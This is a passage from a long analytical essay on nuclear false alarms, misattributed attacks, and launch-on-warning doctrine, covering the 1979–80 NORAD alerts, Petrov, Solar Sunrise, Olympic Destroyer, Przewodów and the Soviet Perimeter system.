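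The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The Pacific aircraft did take off, and according to Hart and Goldwater, it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD therefore knew that there was no attack, but it could not see the false data it was sending to the other command posts.

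It still took half an hour to end the alarm. A real missile launched from Russia at 2:25 would have landed at about the time NORAD issued its formal denial. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous" and sees no good reason for either conference.

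To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to the configuration of 3 June, and on the afternoon of 6 June the error came back. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6 and the one in Maryland 2,020. New software that should have recognised the error did not. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD formally reported no attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

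The chip diagnosis left some questions open. Podvig notes that random 2s do not explain the false counts of 6 and 9,000 missiles, and Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again. But the remedies did not depend on whether the chip was at fault. NORAD changed the format of its line-checking message and installed a display of what it was transmitting. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data SAC received directly before alerting the bombers.

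### The call to Brzezinski

Brzezinski's estimate that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide comes from a story he told Robert Gates about one of these nights. Gates, who later became defense secretary, included it in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes, so in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979.

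The documents it published in 2020 point instead to 3 June 1980. Odom wrote of the Pentagon's conference that night, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." The hour also fits, as does the jump in the false displays from 200 to 2,020. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, moved the call to June after the documents appeared, but still blames the June alarm on the simulation software that caused the November one.

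The rest of the story relies on Brzezinski's memory, as Gates retold it. Odom had joined the threat assessment of March 1980 within a minute of its start. If he was as quick in June, he heard of the alarm at about 2:50, so Brzezinski may have come close to waking the president over a warning that the duty officers had already dismissed by then.

### Why independent sensors help

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the second kind of sensor helps. Suppose that the satellites produce a convincing false alarm ten times a year, that the radars do the same, and that each false alarm fills one ten-minute period. A year has 52,560 such periods. If the errors are independent, they coincide about 10 × 10 / 52,560 = 0.0019 times a year, or once in 526 years. A government that responded whenever either sensor showed an attack would respond to about 20 false alarms a year.

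Requiring both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack raises the chance of missing a real one. If each kind independently detects 95% of real attacks, both will detect only about 90%. Leaders also have to wait for the radars, which uses up several minutes of their decision time.

The calculation changes when the data from both sensors pass through the same equipment, because one failed chip can then look the same on the final display as two sensors agreeing. NORAD told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If two of these errors a year looked like an attack, the total would be 2.0019 false alarms a year, and perfect sensors would reduce it by only 0.1%.

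Officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because data sent directly from the sensors bypassed the shared equipment, but this protection was incomplete. When SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, its officers could check the satellites directly, but data from the radars that tracked such missiles reached them only through NORAD.

### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and the duty officer at the system's command centre, judged the warning false. He waited for confirmation from other sensors, which never came, instead of immediately reporting an attack to his superiors.

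Petrov later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This was a good reason to doubt the warning, since so small a strike would have left the United States open to massive retaliation. The warning system was also newly installed, which was another reason for doubt. His argument about numbers would not have helped in 1979, when American screens showed 1,400 missiles.

The evidence supports the claim that Petrov stopped a false warning at an early stage, but not the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors would still have had to decide how to interpret his report. They too could have waited for the radars, and how they would have reacted is unknown.

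### How close did these alarms come to war?

In June 1980 Harold Brown assured Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, and that there was no chance anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. Starting the bombers' engines, he wrote, was not even the beginning of a retaliatory attack. It was also far milder than SAC's earlier practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Hart and Goldwater also rejected any suggestion that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before a bomber left on an attack mission.

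This argument is convincing for these nights, since no bomber took off in June 1980 and no false alarm led to a Missile Attack Conference. Critics worry more about what could have happened on another night.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, attributes the false alarms to faulty organisation. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, he argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting deeper problems, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. There is good evidence for part of this. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. Hart and Goldwater found that three Air Force commands jointly managed the warning system while a fourth developed its equipment, but saw no sign that this had caused the June alarms. In *Missile Attack Warning System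 Deficiencies*, Odom wanted an outside commission because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problems alone. Even Harold Brown had written to Carter on 7 June that the alarms further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious".

Sagan also argues that the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. The invented figures for the two sensors show why politics matters. If officials put the chance of an attack in any year at one in 1,000, a warning from both satellites and radars has a 32% chance of being real. If a crisis makes them think an attack is 100 times more likely, they will raise that 32% to 98% on the same evidence. A warning from one sensor alone would still have only about a 1% chance of being real.

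The false warnings of June 1980 came at a time of some tension, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no direct military confrontation. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, and Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. None of these led to a launch, so tension alone does not turn a false alarm into a war. But there are too few such cases to show that the risk is small.

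Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear planning, was more concerned about the war plans. He argued that after planners adopted the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s, they weakened the older requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened. An officer who takes eight minutes to dismiss a false warning can keep the president from ordering a mistaken launch only if the plans allow that much time.

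An American alert could also alarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to signs of an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

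Podvig doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much. In June 1980, the officers had direct evidence that there was no attack, yet they kept following checklists because a screen showed random numbers. He asks what would happen if the screen instead showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

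More scepticism would carry its own risk, because a real attack might also look like a fault. Harold Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a genuine one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data in the system. An enemy could plant such data on purpose, but Podvig points out that training officers to expect this could seriously affect their judgement, because it would give them a reason to take even obvious nonsense on their screens as a sign of attack.

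## Real attacks blamed on the wrong party

The American officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 only had to establish that no missiles were coming. When an attack is real, the victim has to work out who carried it out, and the attacker may have framed someone else.

### Catalytic war

Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who later co-founded the Hudson Institute, did much to popularize the idea of catalytic war. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies, according to the Hudson Institute. In the early 1960s he listed catalytic war as one of four ways a nuclear war could begin, along with inadvertence, miscalculation and calculated attack.

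An ambitious government might want such a war in the hope that the United States and the Soviet Union would ruin each other. Kahn also imagined a desperate government, such as India losing a war with China, deciding that its best hope was to use any means it could find to get the United States to attack China and the Soviet Union.

In the usual scenario, a third country would explode a nuclear weapon on American or Soviet soil when the superpowers already expected to fight. It might fire a missile from a submarine or hide a bomb on a ship in a harbour. For the plot to work, the victim would have to blame the other superpower, retaliate before discovering its mistake, and hit hard enough that the other side fought back. If each step had an even chance of happening after the one before it, the plot would work one time in eight.

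Many people thought no government would take that risk. A superpower starting a nuclear war would have little reason to destroy one city and leave its opponent's missiles intact, so the victim would doubt that a single explosion was the other superpower's work (Petrov reasoned the same way about five missiles in 1983). The wrongly accused government would also do everything it could to prove its innocence. If the plot were discovered, the country behind it could expect punishment from both superpowers. Even if the plot succeeded, that country would suffer from the fallout and the collapse of world trade.

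These objections are weaker during a crisis, when the victim already expects an attack from its main rival and may mistake one explosion for the first of many. But the plot also depends on the victim retaliating quickly. A victim with a second-strike capability can wait, and the longer it waits, the more likely the deception is to fail.

The word "catalytic" later acquired another meaning. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang uses it for a small nuclear state's plan to draw in a powerful patron. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa planned to keep its bombs secret unless Soviet-backed forces threatened the country. It would then reveal them privately to Western governments, and test one openly if that didn't bring help. The patron knows which state is pressuring it, so this strategy doesn't depend on mistaken attribution. Kahn had already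 suggested a definition that covered both meanings, under which any small state that embroiled larger ones would count. He wrote that the First World War was catalytic by that definition.

### Tracing an unclaimed nuclear attack

Satellites can usually trace a ballistic missile to a silo within minutes. A missile fired from a submarine in the open sea is harder to attribute, although only six countries operate submarines built to carry nuclear ballistic missiles (the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and India). North Korea has also tested missiles designed for submarines. The brightness of the exhaust and the length of the burn can help analysts identify the type of missile, and naval intelligence may know which submarines were at sea. This evidence might be enough to name a likely culprit within the hour, but not to rule out the others. Cruise missiles are harder to trace because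 they fly low and have no large rocket plume for a satellite to follow. A bomb delivered by ship or lorry has no trajectory to trace. In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, and the president has only minutes to decide how to respond.

After a nuclear explosion, investigators would use nuclear forensics, the analysis of radioactive material to trace its source. Aircraft would filter particles from the air downwind, and ground teams would collect fallout near the crater. Laboratories would then measure the isotopes, the variants of each element that differ in mass, to determine whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, and how highly the uranium was enriched or roughly how long the plutonium had spent in a reactor. They would also use the amount of unburnt fuel to estimate how efficient the bomb was, and therefore how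 advanced its design was.

The basic facts might be available a day or two after the explosion, but a detailed reconstruction could take weeks. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, an American aircraft picked up debris over the North Pacific five days later. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, after scientists had checked the results. The process had taken 25 days, even though there was only one plausible suspect. Laboratories are faster now, but aircraft still have to find the debris and bring it back.

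Investigators can match debris to a source only if they have something to compare it with. A working group of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science called for wider international databases of nuclear material in *Nuclear Forensics* (2008), but governments closely guard the composition of their weapons material. Even a perfect match identifies only the country that made the material, and that country is not the attacker if someone stole it.

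Sometimes investigators have no debris to examine. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash far to the south of Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Aircraft searched for fallout and found none. A White House panel concluded that the signal was probably not from an explosion. Many later analysts suspect an Israeli test, though no government has admitted to one.

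An attack on a city would leave far more evidence than a flash over an empty ocean. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the culprits would probably not stay anonymous. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 36 of the 37 terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. This is good evidence that investigators would eventually identify the culprits, but little evidence of what a president would know in the first hour.

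### Solar Sunrise, 1998

On 1 February 1998 hackers began breaking into unclassified American military computers. They eventually got into at least 11 systems, many at air force bases. The Pentagon relied on these networks for the logistics, administration and accounting it needed to move its forces. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had shut weapons inspectors out of some sites, and military action seemed imminent.

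In the hacking case they code-named Solar Sunrise, investigators suspected Iraq, partly because of the timing and partly because the hackers were systematically choosing military targets. One trail also ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive's collection of documents on the case.

The hackers had in fact routed their traffic through a series of other people's computers. Investigators needed court orders and the owners' help to trace it. Harvard University handed over its system records on 13 February, and the owner of another machine agreed to stop deleting old log entries. The FBI then raided two homes in Cloverdale, a small town north of San Francisco, and caught a teenager in the middle of a computer break-in, according to a news report from the time. An older teenager in Israel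 had been guiding him and another local boy. Finding them took about three weeks.

U.S. officials suspected Iraq but never firmly blamed it, although short accounts of the case tend to say that they did. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly called the attack the most organised and systematic the Pentagon had yet seen. But he later said, in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that after about a week officials were convinced they were probably dealing with hackers, although the overseas connection left them unsure. On 26 February officials were still investigating but had found no evidence that the intruders wanted to disrupt the deployment, according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998).

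The declassified documents describe an investigation and a rush to install security patches, but no plan to retaliate for the intrusions. The danger arose because the intrusions coincided with the Gulf crisis. The United States was already preparing to bomb Iraq over the inspections, and accusing Iraq of a cyberattack would have strengthened the case for bombing. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached a deal with Baghdad on 23 February, while the hackers were still at large.

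### The 2018 Winter Olympics

Shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware spread through the organisers' networks. It cut off the wifi and took down the website, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets. It also disabled the ski lifts at a nearby resort. The organisers confirmed the attack two days later but refused to say who was behind it, according to SBS's *Games organisers confirm cyber attack, won't reveal source*.

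Security companies quickly found conflicting clues. Intezer Labs reported code shared with Chinese hacking groups, though some of it came from a tool that anyone could download. Other features resembled NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments had traced or would soon trace to Russia. The method of wiping files matched one used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, but anyone could have copied that method from a published description. Cisco Talos, the security research group that set out these overlaps, concluded later that month that no one could tell from the software alone who had made it.

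The strongest clue linking the Olympic attack to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, the Rich header, in the programs they build, and analysts can use it as a fingerprint. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found a header that exactly matched Lazarus software and nothing else in their collection. Some of them remained sceptical, because Lazarus protected its files with passwords of 30 or more characters and this program used "123". North Korea also had an obvious reason not to spoil the ceremony, since Kim Jong-un's sister was there. When the researchers compared the header with the code by hand, they found that the two didn't match and that someone had copied the header from Lazarus software.

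Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, four weeks after the attack. It largely cleared North Korea but did not identify the culprit. Some of the attackers' habits resembled those of a Russian-speaking group, but the researchers could not tell whether that group was responsible or someone was framing it too.

American intelligence officials had been faster, saying anonymously by late February that Russian military spies had carried out the attack and posed as North Koreans, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*. Formal accusations did not come until October 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against members of Russia's military intelligence agency, two of whom had allegedly written parts of the program. On the same day, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against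 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said the agency was responsible with a likelihood of 95% or more, and that the agency had also tried to pass for Chinese hackers.

No government publicly blamed North Korea or is known to have prepared a reprisal against it. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) warned that an American mistake could have led to sanctions or war. Damage to diplomacy was a more realistic danger, since governments were then hoping to rebuild relations with North Korea after years of tension, according to CyberScoop.

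### Przewodów, 2022

At about 3:40 p.m. on 15 November 2022, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Russia fired at least 85 missiles at Ukraine that day. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

Photographs of the debris soon led some analysts to suspect an S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence missile that Ukraine uses (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). But more than four hours after the explosion, the Associated Press, citing one anonymous American intelligence official, sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Within minutes, prominent media figures called on NATO to act. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, blamed Russia and called the strike "a very significant escalation".

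The Polish government raised its military readiness, summoned the Russian ambassador and considered invoking Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for consultations when a member feels threatened. Officials were careful in public. The foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made, which was also true of Ukraine's S-300s, and President Andrzej Duda said Poland was still establishing where the missile had come from.

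President Biden, at a summit in Indonesia, said overnight that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Three American officials told the Associated Press that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired it at an incoming Russian missile, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland* (2022). By the following afternoon, Duda and NATO's secretary general had publicly accepted this as the likely explanation. Poland's prime minister said Article 4 would probably not be needed, according to Notes from Poland's *It may not be necessary to launch NATO Article 4* (2022). The Associated Press published a correction.

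Polish investigators took ten months to confirm that Ukraine had launched the missile that killed two Poles in Przewodów. The missile could fly no more than about 90 kilometres, which ruled out Russia and also Belarus, which was 150 kilometres away, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023). In September 2023 the justice minister said that prosecutors had "categorically" established that the missile was Ukraine's. But Ukraine has never answered the prosecutors' requests for help, and the inquiry was still suspended in October 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Śledztwo w sprawie rakiety, która zabiła dwóch Polaków* (2026).

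Duda has since claimed that Zelenskyy pressed him to blame Russia in order to pull Poland into the war, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Poland’s Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War*. If so, Ukraine tried to use an accident for a catalytic purpose. But Duda's reading of Zelenskyy's motives is weak evidence, and Zelenskyy may simply have believed what he said on a day when Russia was bombarding his country.

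Suspecting Russia was reasonable. On the night of 19–20 November 2026, three missiles that really were Russian came down in Poland. *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the authorities first counted two missiles and probably a drone. By 23 November prosecutors had found the remains of Kh-101 cruise missiles at all three sites, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Sprawa trzech rosyjskich rakiet w prokuraturze w Lublinie* (2026). They then began examining the missiles' engines, navigation systems and warheads. Investigators identified the weapon from the wreckage within days, but the wreckage alone could not show whether Russia had meant to hit Poland.

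### Why some corrections took longer

| Case | Officials favour another explanation | Formal finding or identification |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | About one week | About three weeks |
| Winter Olympics | About two weeks | Two years and eight months |
| Przewodów | Overnight | Ten months |

Officials corrected the Przewodów mistake fastest because they had evidence of the missile's path and debris on the ground in a friendly country. Records of the computer intrusions were scattered among private owners in several countries, whom investigators had to find and persuade or compel to help. The Przewodów case is encouraging for nuclear warning because sensors can also track a ballistic missile's path. But even a one-night correction takes many times longer than the 30-minute flight of a long-range missile.

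The Olympics case also shows that a government can know who was behind an attack long before there is public proof. Cisco Talos pointed out that organisations with intercepted messages or human informants may be the least willing to share what they know, because doing so could expose their sources. A government may therefore be confident within weeks but unable for years to convince its allies or the neighbours of a wrongly accused rival.

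### Do governments retaliate on weak evidence?

Skeptics about the danger of misidentification argue that governments rarely retaliate hard when they are unsure who attacked them. All three cases fit that view. The United States didn't bomb Iraq over the intrusions, no government is known to have punished North Korea for the Olympics attack, and Poland only raised its readiness and considered consultations. Lin-Greenberg's finding that leaders often pull back also fits.

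But restraint was easy in these cases, because two of the attacks killed nobody, the third killed two people, and none threatened the victim's ability to respond later. Officials also doubted early on that the first suspect was responsible, so the cases don't show what a government does when it is confident and wrong. The record is also biased toward restraint, because a mistake is documented only if someone discovers it, and a government that has already retaliated has little reason to keep investigating.

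Governments have acted on weaker or disputed evidence after deadlier attacks. In August 1998, six months after Solar Sunrise, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed more than 200 people. The United States correctly blamed al-Qaeda, but one of the targets it struck in reply was a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The case against the factory rested largely on a soil sample said to contain an ingredient of nerve gas, and the United States never proved that the plant made chemical weapons. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. India may well have been right about the gunmen's backers, but it published little of its evidence before it struck Pakistan on 7 May, beginning four days of fighting between two nuclear powers. Both governments had time to check,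 since the United States struck 13 days after the embassy bombings and India 15 days after the shootings, but neither waited for evidence that would convince others.

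## Forces that let leaders wait, and plans that do not

The United States in 1998 and India in 2025 could wait two weeks to retaliate without risking the loss of their armed forces. A government that suspects a nuclear attack can wait only if enough of its weapons would survive one. In the earlier example of a defender looking for a second piece of evidence, waiting was better only if the chance of still being able to retaliate was above about 68%. From the late 1950s the nuclear powers spent heavily on raising that chance, but they also drew up plans to fire their most vulnerable missiles within minutes of a warning.

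### Striking second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND Corporation strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a weapon deters an attacker only if it can survive the attack and still hit back. Many people in the 1950s assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombers would make aggression a folly even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem, because a $16 million missile could destroy a squadron and its tankers on the ground, and these cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years.

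Besides surviving an attack, a retaliatory force had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might be in shelters. Wohlstetter wrote that if each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first, the two sides would be like gunfighters in a Western, and holding fire would be extremely risky. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether even two rational governments could be caught in this situation, each growing more afraid because it knew that the other was afraid too.

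Forces that can survive a surprise attack reduce the incentive to strike first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 60 units in a war it started, 100 in a war its enemy started, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first gives the smaller expected loss once the country thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If both sides had forces that could survive, striking first would help very little, and the two losses might be 95 and 100. The country would then have to think an attack was more than 95% likely. Its enemy can work this out too, and so has less reason to fear a sudden attack.

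Good warning can also protect weapons by giving crews time to launch them. Schelling pointed out that warning systems and weapons that can survive an attack compete for the same money and lead to different behaviour in a crisis. If a force depends on warning, its leaders may have to choose between the risk of starting a war by mistake and the risk of losing the force.

### What gave leaders more time

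Submarines removed the danger that a surprise attack would destroy a country's whole nuclear force. The first American submarine armed with ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960. In principle submarines give leaders weeks to decide, because they can stay hidden at sea for two months or more. Wohlstetter foresaw their weakness, which is that an enemy could jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send the orders.

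Hardened silos protected land-based missiles from near misses, and spacing the silos apart kept one warhead from destroying more than one missile. How much time this gave leaders depended on the accuracy of the enemy's warheads. Suppose an enemy fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. If each warhead has a 30% chance of destroying its target, about 490 missiles survive, and the government can decide what to do after the attack. If better accuracy raises that chance to 80%, only about 40 survive, so the government must fire its missiles before the warheads land or lose most of them.

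Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but they can take off on a doubtful warning because they can come back. Under a procedure called fail-safe, later renamed positive control, American bombers that took off on warning would return to base unless they received a further order to attack. The alternative was to send them off with orders to attack unless recalled. If 200 bombers took off under those orders after a false alarm, and each had a 1% chance of missing the recall, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would start a war. With fail-safe, the same rate of radio failure during a real attack would keep only about two of the 200 from reaching their targets. The procedure gave leaders several more hours to decide, roughly as long as a bomber could stay in the air.

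For much of the 1960s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) also kept some armed bombers in the air at all times so that they did not depend on warning. SAC ended these flights in 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Schelling had argued that a force can be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war, because a country with bombers safely in the air has less need to react to ambiguous evidence. The United States took its bombers off daily alert in 1991, so they would now need preparation before they could give leaders more time to decide.

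Airborne command posts reduced the danger that an attack on Washington and a few headquarters would leave nobody able to order retaliation. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command always had a general in the air who could take over if an attack destroyed its headquarters. Other aircraft could carry the president, or relay orders to submarines through antenna wires several kilometres long. These planes could operate for many hours, and longer with refuelling in the air, which helped leaders use the time that submarines gave them to decide.

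In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, to prevent a rogue officer, an ally or a thief from using one. Locks do not directly give a president more time, but they let a government disperse its weapons in a crisis without giving everyone who holds one the power to use it. They work only if commanders take them seriously. Blair said that when he served in a missile crew in the early 1970s, SAC had set the unlocking code to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied using such a code. Locks cannot prevent a mistaken launch that the president has ordered, because the order contains the codes.

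### Launch on warning, minute by minute

Leaders cannot call back a missile. Wohlstetter expected them to wait for much clearer evidence before firing one than before sending up bombers, but launching on warning leaves little time to gather it. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the timeline that Global Zero published, describes the American response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles:

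| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the launch |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that it is an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
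| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews verify the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire |

The president has about seven minutes to decide, the most that Gates allows in his memoir, which gives a range of three to seven. The briefing beforehand takes about one minute and covers the threat, the options and the expected deaths in Russia. The defense secretary and other advisers may not join the call in time. If the radars do not confirm the attack until minute 15, the president has only two minutes left to consider both kinds of evidence.

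According to NTI, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, a president who ordered a missile launch and then learned that the alarm was false could not cancel the order. The missiles would take about half an hour to reach Russia, and officers might know for most of that time that the launch was a mistake.

Almost the only reason to hurry is the missiles in silos. In Blair's timeline, the submarines begin to fire only after Russian warheads have started to land, and the bombers do not attack until 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

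### Why planners adopted launch under attack

In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, noted that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before they were destroyed, according to the National Security Archive. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 called firing on warning "the best military answer" to submarine-launched missiles that might prevent the silos from launching. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the option entered the war plans and official policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. By then the Soviet Union was deploying accurate missiles with several warheads each, and American planners no longer expected most of the silos to survive. They often called the option "launch under attack", which implies stronger evidence than a first warning.

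The submarines could have retaliated anyway, but their missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy well-protected Soviet targets. Under Cold War doctrine, deterrence also required the ability to retaliate even after a massive attack with little warning (Congressional Research Service, 2024). An enemy that expected to hit empty silos would have less reason to attack them. In his nuclear directive of July 1980, Carter told planners to prepare the option of launching on warning but said that the United States would not rely on it.

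Blair thought that in practice it did. He had written a highly classified analysis of nuclear command systems for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), he argued that command centres on both sides were so vulnerable that neither military could count on organising retaliation after an attack. Both therefore prepared to fire before the warheads landed. He also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, SAC's successor, mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

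His account gives good reason to doubt that the option is just one among many, but it does not show that a president would use it. A president could refuse to act on a warning, especially one outside a crisis, and leave retaliation to the submarines.

### What the United States, Russia and China plan now

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States could still launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. Critics who want to give up the option altogether also argue that US submarines could withstand one.

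Russian leaders describe launch on warning more openly. In 2018 President Putin said that Russia would use nuclear weapons once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. Russia's published doctrine of 2020 listed reliable data about such a missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use, and a 2024 revision added a massive attack by aircraft, drones or cruise missiles crossing the border. But Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning, and that its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their soil before retaliating. If Russia is still that cautious, its practice may be safer than its declarations suggest.

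China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not have launched on warning. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, China is now moving towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture and has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. The report also says that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes. China has not confirmed that it plans to launch on warning, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

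### Perimeter and other orders given in advance

A government can also keep its threat of retaliation credible by arranging in advance for others to carry it out. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Each new British prime minister writes letters for the commanders of the country's missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. Neither arrangement requires a leader to act within minutes, but both depend on officers judging correctly that the conditions for using their authority have been met.

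The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, the crew there could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

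Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders do not know what it can do now or how free its crew would be to refuse to launch.

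Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, told *Wired* in 2009 that it was meant to restrain leaders as well as to guarantee retaliation. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which supports his account, because a secret system could reassure the Soviet leaders who knew about it but could not deter the Americans.

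Because Perimeter required an actual explosion, a satellite error like the one Petrov faced could not have set it off by itself. But the sensors could not identify who had caused the explosion. A third country's bomb that destroyed Moscow and cut its communications would meet both of the system's tests. The crew might then retaliate against the United States, and nobody with more information could stop them.

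### Are automated threats more credible?

A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to make believable, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could help, since a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

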